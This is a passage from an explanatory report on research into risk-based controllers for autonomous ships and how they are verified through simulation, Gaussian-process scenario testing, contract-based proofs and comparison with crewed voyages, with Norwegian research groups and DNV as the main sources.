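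The simulated ship was an 81.5-metre coastal cargo vessel with one propeller, a main engine, two diesel generators and a shaft generator that can also work as an electric motor. It had three machinery modes:

- Power take-out (PTO): the main engine drives the propeller and supplies the ship's electricity through the shaft generator. This was the cheapest mode in the study.
- Mechanical (MEC): the main engine drives the propeller, and one diesel generator supplies the electricity. The optimiser used this as the safer, more expensive alternative.
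- Power take-in (PTI): the diesel generators power the propeller through the shaft generator.

The risk model assesses how likely the ship is to lose propulsion and whether it could recover before drifting aground. For each point on a proposed route, a simulator cuts the power and lets the ship drift with the wind and current to find the "time to grounding". The model then compares this time with how long each possible restart would take.

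Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship loses propulsion once per 1,000 hours on average. It can recover by restarting the main engine, which works in time in 70% of cases, or by starting a generator, which works in time in 80%. If the two are independent, both fail in $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$ of cases. Closer to a lee shore, the chances of their working in time drop to 20% and 40%, so both fail in $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of cases. The risk of grounding is then eight times as high, although the ship is no more likely to lose propulsion.

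Time to grounding is a clear improvement on the earlier wind cost, which in one test moved a waypoint south for no good reason. It accounts for the ship's speed, heading and drift, and has a meaning an engineer can check.

The test took place in about 14 square kilometres of water near Ålesund. The planned route ran straight across a small island, so the chart software generated one detour through a narrow strait and another around the other side. The optimiser divided each detour into 20 segments and adjusted the position and machinery mode for each, using 30 candidates per segment and 100 rounds. The wind speed was 10 metres per second and the current speed 1 metre per second.

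On both detours the optimiser chose PTO for most of the way and switched to MEC where a drifting ship would soon hit land. Each detour also had a waypoint closer to an island than the earlier distance-based planner had allowed, because the new cost accounts for how the ship moves and drifts. At one waypoint in the strait, the optimiser moved the route away from the shore and stayed in PTO because this lowered the expected cost. The strait was faster but had a higher grounding risk, and the optimiser chose the slower detour because its total expected cost was lower.

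The result shows that the trade-off works in principle, but not how much the method would reduce fuel use or risk. Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen chose the cost weights and the location to produce interesting behaviour, and the costs have meaning only relative to each other. In the simulation, switching modes was instantaneous and added no cost, so the optimiser could change machinery for a single short segment, which would be undesirable on a real ship. The researchers recommend a hazard analysis before any industrial use, to find accident scenarios missing from the model.

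### Which design suits which decision

A Bayesian network is the better choice when the danger depends on things that charts don't show, such as fog or an unreliable sensor, and the controller has only a few settings to choose from. However, it can need a very large number of probabilities. A single node in the 2020 example would need 17,496. The planner's three risk terms have six coefficients in total, which are much easier to tune, although tuning doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

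Cost terms in model predictive control (MPC) suit hazards that can be described geometrically, where the controller must plan a smooth path and constantly revise it. Particle swarm optimisation suits routes that depend on an either-or choice, such as the machinery mode. A ship could use more than one of these methods, with a network choosing the speed and a planner setting the path.

None of the designs settles which measure of risk a controller should use. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) notes that a risk model for a highly autonomous system must produce output that the control system can use directly in its decisions. Utne (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, still describes this as a challenge. She calls for measures that combine place and time, cover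 both immediate and long-term risk, and account for uncertainty. The distance-based costs do little of this, and time to grounding does more, but only for ships that lose power.

### How new was the approach?

Utne's 2024 remark that she knew of no others working in this way is too broad if she meant controllers that act on risk. The 2016 collision-avoidance method mentioned earlier is one example. Another is a doctoral thesis at NTNU itself, *Risk-based Traffic Rules Compliant Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships* (2022), which covered risk-based control under the traffic rules that Blindheim's planner did not account for.

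Dhyani, Wang and colleagues, including researchers at Delft University of Technology, were also working on the problem. Their 2024 paper, *A POMDP model-based online risk mitigation method for autonomous inland vessels*, used a method for choosing actions when the true state of the system is uncertain. It came out after Utne's interview that year, so she may not have known about it.

The remark is easier to defend if "this way" means starting with a systematic hazard analysis and deriving the controller from it. Blindheim, Johansen and Utne make a narrower claim of this kind, that to their knowledge they were the first to couple qualitative risk analysis explicitly with MPC. Blindheim had already published a risk-based MPC planner for emergencies with Sébastien Gros and Tor Arne Johansen, so the new element was the 13-step procedure leading from the STPA to the cost function. The earlier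 work mentioned here doesn't contradict their claim.

By 2026 the approach had spread, mostly through work by Utne and her colleagues. NTNU's publication list for her includes a 2025 paper on supervisory risk control for drones that inspect industrial sites and a 2026 chapter on real-time, risk-aware obstacle avoidance. When Utne won the BREACH grant in April 2024, she told Norwegian SciTech News that the new project was a "unique application of risk science" and that it would need new theory and methods.

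## Testing the controller in simulation, on recorded voyages and on the water

Blindheim, Johansen and Utne judged their simulated routes near Giske by looking at plots of them. That works for a handful of routes, but not for the thousands of combinations of traffic, weather and faults that an autonomous ship may meet. Tobias Torben's doctoral work aimed to write requirements in a form that a computer can check, so that software could run and score the simulations. Several other safety-critical industries use such formal methods, but shipping has no tradition of doing so, according to Torben (2023).

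### From a hazard to a test

In *Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships* (2019), Rokseth, Haugen and Utne used STPA to determine what to test. Their method starts from a loss scenario, which is a way an unsafe control action could come about. The analyst works out which variables would reveal the scenario, what limit they must stay within and which tests could check that limit.

The ORCAS-funded paper applies this to online consequence analysis, which extends the check already used on dynamic positioning ships. The software estimates how well the ship could still manoeuvre after the worst single failure possible with the current machinery settings, such as the loss of one electrical distribution and the thrusters it feeds. It then simulates whether the ship would keep its distance from obstacles. If it would not, the ship needs a different route or a more robust machinery configuration.

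Rokseth and colleagues identified 28 scenarios in which the software could approve an unsafe route and worked through two of them.

In one, the software underestimates how much power or thrust a failure would take away. The estimated loss must never be smaller than the actual loss, and the paper proposes three ways to check this:

- A system expert reads the documentation, looking for missing factors and questionable assumptions.
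- Testers trigger each candidate failure in a detailed simulator, with many machinery configurations, and compare the simulated loss with the estimate.
- At sea, the ship sails in a straight line at a fixed speed while testers trigger as many of the failures as they can. They log the maximum output of each remaining actuator and compare it with the simulator's.

The sea trial mainly tests the simulator. It also requires a way to trigger failures on a real ship, which is easier to include at the design stage than to add later. This is one of the paper's arguments for planning tests early.

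In the other scenario, the operator ashore tries to change the route while the ship is in a mode that doesn't allow it. The real autopilot rejects the change, but the simulated autopilot inside the consequence analysis accepts it. The simulation therefore predicts an evasive turn that the ship won't make. Statistics on equipment failures would not reveal this fault, because nothing has broken. The proposed checks are to compare the logic of the two autopilots and confirm the result at sea.

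Rokseth and colleagues proposed these tests but did not carry them out, and some of the criteria need tightening. One requires the difference between the sea trial and the simulator to be "reasonably small" but gives no figure. The limit on estimated losses rules out only underestimates, so software that always predicted a total loss of power would satisfy it while sending the ship on needless detours. A larger problem is that the limit must hold in every circumstance, and nobody can simulate them all.

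### Scoring a simulated voyage

Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, developed a way to search a large set of scenarios without running them all. They wrote the requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for exact statements about how measured quantities change over time. In this language, "always stay at least 100 metres away" becomes

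$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\bigl(d(t) \ge 100\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $T$ is the length of the run and $d(t)$ is the distance to the other vessel at time $t$. The robustness score is the smallest margin during the run:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \bigl(d(t) - 100\bigr)$$

Suppose the ship's closest approach is 180 metres in one simulation, 104 in another and 85 in a third. The scores are 80, 4 and −15, so the ship passes twice and fails once. The scores also show that the second run came close to failing, which a plain pass or fail would not, so similar scenarios are worth examining more closely.

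The score for "eventually come within 50 metres of the destination" is 50 minus the ship's closest distance to the destination in metres. If the ship must also keep its distance from other vessels, the combined score is the lower of the two, so a ship that stays at the quay fails even if it never comes near another vessel. When one requirement is in metres and another in knots, someone has to choose a common scale, and that choice affects which near-failures stand out.

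Torben and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. They wrote requirements for safe distance, mission completion and compliance with the collision regulations (COLREGs).

The collision regulations are the hardest of these to put into formulas because they rely on a sailor's judgement. Under Rule 17, a vessel with right of way must normally hold its course and speed, but it must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. A formula has to define that moment in numbers, and if they are wrong, the software will check for the wrong behaviour.

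### Choosing the next scenario

A scenario has parameters such as the other vessel's speed, course and starting position. Five parameters with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations. Simulating them one after another, at ten seconds each, would take about a year.

Torben and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested scenarios from the scores of similar ones. It also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. With invented numbers, suppose the model starts by expecting a score of 50 metres everywhere, with a standard deviation of 40. The first simulation then scores 20. If an untested scenario has a correlation of $r$ with the tested one, its predicted score and standard deviation become

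$$50 + r\,(20 - 50) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 40\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

| Untested scenario | Correlation | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Score minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the tested one | 0.8 | 26 | 24 | −22 |
| Very different | 0.1 | 47 | 40 | −33 |

The similar scenario has the lower predicted score, but the very different one could score worse because the first simulation provides almost no information about it. A program that always tests the scenario with the lowest value in the last column would run the very different one next. The 2022 method also directs tests towards scenarios with low predicted scores or high uncertainty.

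Testing stops when a simulation violates the requirement, or when the predictions cover the whole range of scenarios at the chosen confidence level. In this example, the second condition could mean the value in the last column is above zero for every scenario.

In the case study, the method achieved this coverage in a feasible time. It also found failures that Torben and colleagues considered difficult to detect by hand or by brute force. Developers can replay the scenario that produced each failure. After changing the controller, they need to test it again, because the old scores apply only to the previous version.

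### What a pass is worth

A single failed run proves that the controller can violate the requirement in the simulator. A pass is weaker evidence, partly because the Gaussian process is usually built on the assumption that similar scenarios have similar scores. A collision-avoidance system may turn to port in one encounter and to starboard in an almost identical one, so the score can change abruptly. A narrow band of failures could therefore lie between two scenarios that passed.

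A margin of two standard deviations corresponds to roughly 98% confidence for each scenario taken separately, if the model's assumptions hold. The chance that at least one scenario in the whole range fails can be much higher than 2%.

The result also covers only the conditions that the testers varied. If every simulation has one other vessel, a pass provides no evidence about meeting two. If the simulated rudder responds faster than the real one, the ship may fail in an encounter that it passed in simulation. So even though the requirement is a precise logical formula, passing the tests gives only statistical evidence about how the ship behaves in the simulator and does not prove that it is safe.

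### Contracts between components

Formal proof is possible for smaller questions. *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (Torben, Smogeli and colleagues, 2023) divides a control system into components and gives each one a contract. The contract lists assumptions about the component's surroundings and the guarantees the component must meet when those assumptions hold. The paper demonstrates the method on an autonomous passenger ferry.

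Designers first use a hazard analysis to derive a contract for the whole vessel. They then divide the vessel into components, give each a more detailed contract, and define simulations to test whether the component meets it. Finally, they repeat the checks at each level of the system. The team wrote the contracts in the syntax of Z3, an automated theorem prover that can check whether they are compatible.

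Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, with funding from other projects. By then, Torben worked for the company Zeabuz. The ferry in the paper follows a fixed path and avoids collisions by adjusting its speed. A motion planner sends commands to the dynamic positioning system, which moves the ferry.

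The planner guarantees that its next command will keep the ferry in a safe state. This guarantee depends on four assumptions, each of which another part of the system must make true:

| The planner assumes | Who or what must provide it |
|---|---|
| A valid route and a safe minimum distance | The person or system that configures the ferry |
| Sufficiently accurate data on obstacles, including their predicted movements | The situational awareness system |
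| Sufficiently accurate data on the ferry's own position and motion | The situational awareness system |
| Sufficiently accurate movement in response to commands | The dynamic positioning system |

Suppose the ferry must stay 20 metres from obstacles. The estimated position of an obstacle can be wrong by 3 metres and the ferry's own position by 1 metre, and the ferry can stray 2 metres from the commanded position. These numbers are invented. If the planner always leaves 26 metres, the true distance is at least

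$$26 - 3 - 1 - 2 = 20$$

A theorem prover can search for any combination of permitted errors that brings the ferry closer than 20 metres to an obstacle. If there is none, the contracts together guarantee that distance. Suppose a supplier installs a cheaper camera that raises the obstacle error to 5 metres. The guaranteed distance falls to 18 metres, and the prover finds a counterexample. The engineers can then increase the planner's margin to 28 metres and leave the positioning system's contract unchanged.

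This proof covers only the contracts, so tests are still needed to show that the camera's error stays within 3 metres in heavy rain. Glomsrud and colleagues had not yet put numbers on the accuracy limits in their published contract, and they left the ferry's assumptions about its environment for later work. One assumption for the situational awareness system is that obstacles behave in ways typical of the location, which can't be guaranteed for a kayaker.

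A supervisory risk controller would be harder to fit into this scheme because its main input is a probability, and a single voyage can't show that a probability was wrong.

### The evidence DNV looks for

Six of the nine people who wrote the 2024 ferry paper worked at DNV, a classification society, so the paper gives a good idea of how DNV's researchers think about evidence. It distinguishes observations of how a component behaves, insight into how it works inside, and circumstantial evidence of the developer's competence. Observations can come from trials, simulations or normal operation. For the ferry, Glomsrud and colleagues did not consider observations of real crossings sufficient on their own.

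DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* takes the same position on highly automated ships in general. It describes SEAOPS, a fishing vessel project in which DNV set out to develop a tool for automatic, large-scale simulation testing. DNV's approach therefore includes simulation alongside sea trials, but these are research aims, not binding rules.

The ferry paper also leaves open how to use a contract to choose test scenarios, how to score the results, and how accurately the simulator must represent the ship's surroundings.

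### Comparing the controller with a crew

In a 2023 study, Johansen and colleagues connected the SRC to its STPA-based Bayesian network and an electronic navigational chart. They then used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to check the control system against safety and performance requirements. The performance requirements matter because a ship can easily stay safe by hardly moving.

Johansen and colleagues also compared the system with an existing crewed ship, using experimental data from two coastal routes. The SRC's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crewed ship's. They called the results promising and concluded that the method leads to "intelligent and safe behavior".

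The similarity is useful evidence because experienced crews usually sail safely without wasting much time. A controller that went too fast through narrow waters or too slowly along an open coast would have stood out. The test also covered the combined effect of the network's probabilities and the assumed costs, which are hard to check separately.

It provides much less evidence about accidents, however, because almost all voyages end safely. Researchers would need about 30,000 voyages without a serious accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Tests on two routes can reveal odd behaviour but can't establish an accident rate.

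Small differences in timing can also matter more than how closely the controller matches the crew overall. Suppose a crew slows from 14 to 8 knots before a narrow strait and the controller does the same two minutes later. The delay raises the average speed over a two-hour voyage by only 0.1 knots, but the ship travels more than 860 metres in those two minutes, which could take it well into the strait.

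Recorded voyages are also limited when other ships are nearby, because those ships reacted to what the crew did, and a recording can't show how they would have reacted to a different decision. The comparison is therefore least informative where the controller departs from the crew's choice.

A crew is also not always the right model. In the Helge Ingstad collision, Utne's own example, the crew misunderstood the situation, and a useful risk controller would have acted differently. Rokseth and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, which examined past accidents and found that unmanned ships might have avoided many of them. But crews sometimes prevent accidents by improvising, and Rokseth and colleagues add that crews may have prevented countless other accidents in ways that an unmanned ship could not.

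A harder test would use scenarios in which the right decision is known but ordinary crews often get it wrong. Researchers could also add problems such as a radar failure or sudden fog to the recorded data and check whether the SRC slows the ship in time.

### Trials on the water

Utne told Norwegian SciTech News that ORCAS and UNLOCK had included "simulations with real vessels" as well as the experiments on Grethe. The article gives no date or location for the experiments and doesn't identify the controller on board, so it isn't evidence that the SRC worked at sea.

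Torben's thesis includes both full-scale and model-scale experiments. The clearest full-scale example is *Control Allocation for Double-ended Ferries with Full-scale Experimental Results* (Torben, Brodtkorb and Sørensen, 2020). Control allocation, which divides the total force a vessel needs among its thrusters, takes place in the execution layer, far below the SRC's decisions about speed and machinery.

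The ferry was probably milliAmpere, a prototype that NTNU has used in several research projects since 2017. Torben co-wrote a paper summarising experience with it (Brekke, Eide et al., 2022). The paper lists full-scale tests of motion planning, motion control, collision avoidance, docking, target tracking and localisation. A risk controller would rely on several of these functions, but the list does not include risk-based control.

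The NTNU thesis *Online risk modeling for autonomous ships with experimental results* reports tests of dynamic positioning controllers on a scale model in the university's Marine Cybernetics laboratory. A separate part of the thesis develops an online model of collision risk. The experiments did not test this risk model, although the title can give the impression that they did.

| Vessel and place | Date | What the researchers tested | Was a risk controller in charge? |
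|---|---|---|---|
| Grethe, location not stated | By June 2024 | Work from ORCAS or UNLOCK | Not stated |
| Double-ended ferry, probably milliAmpere | Published 2020 | Division of thrust among thrusters | No |
| milliAmpere, NTNU's ferry prototype | From 2017 | Navigation, motion control, collision avoidance and docking | None reported |
| Scale model, Marine Cybernetics laboratory at NTNU | Not stated | Dynamic positioning | None reported |

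None of these accounts describes a full-scale trial in which the SRC chose a ship's speed or machinery mode. The comparison with the manned ship comes closest, but it tested whether the controller's decisions resembled a crew's, not what would happen if a ship acted on them.

As an intermediate step, the SRC could run on a crewed ship, with its recommendations recorded while the crew stayed in control. This would expose the risk model to real sensor noise and changing weather with little added danger. The crew could also note when a recommendation seemed wrong, before anyone knew how the situation would end.

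Utne described the next step as more thorough testing of the models and algorithms in field studies, including tests with several vessels at once.
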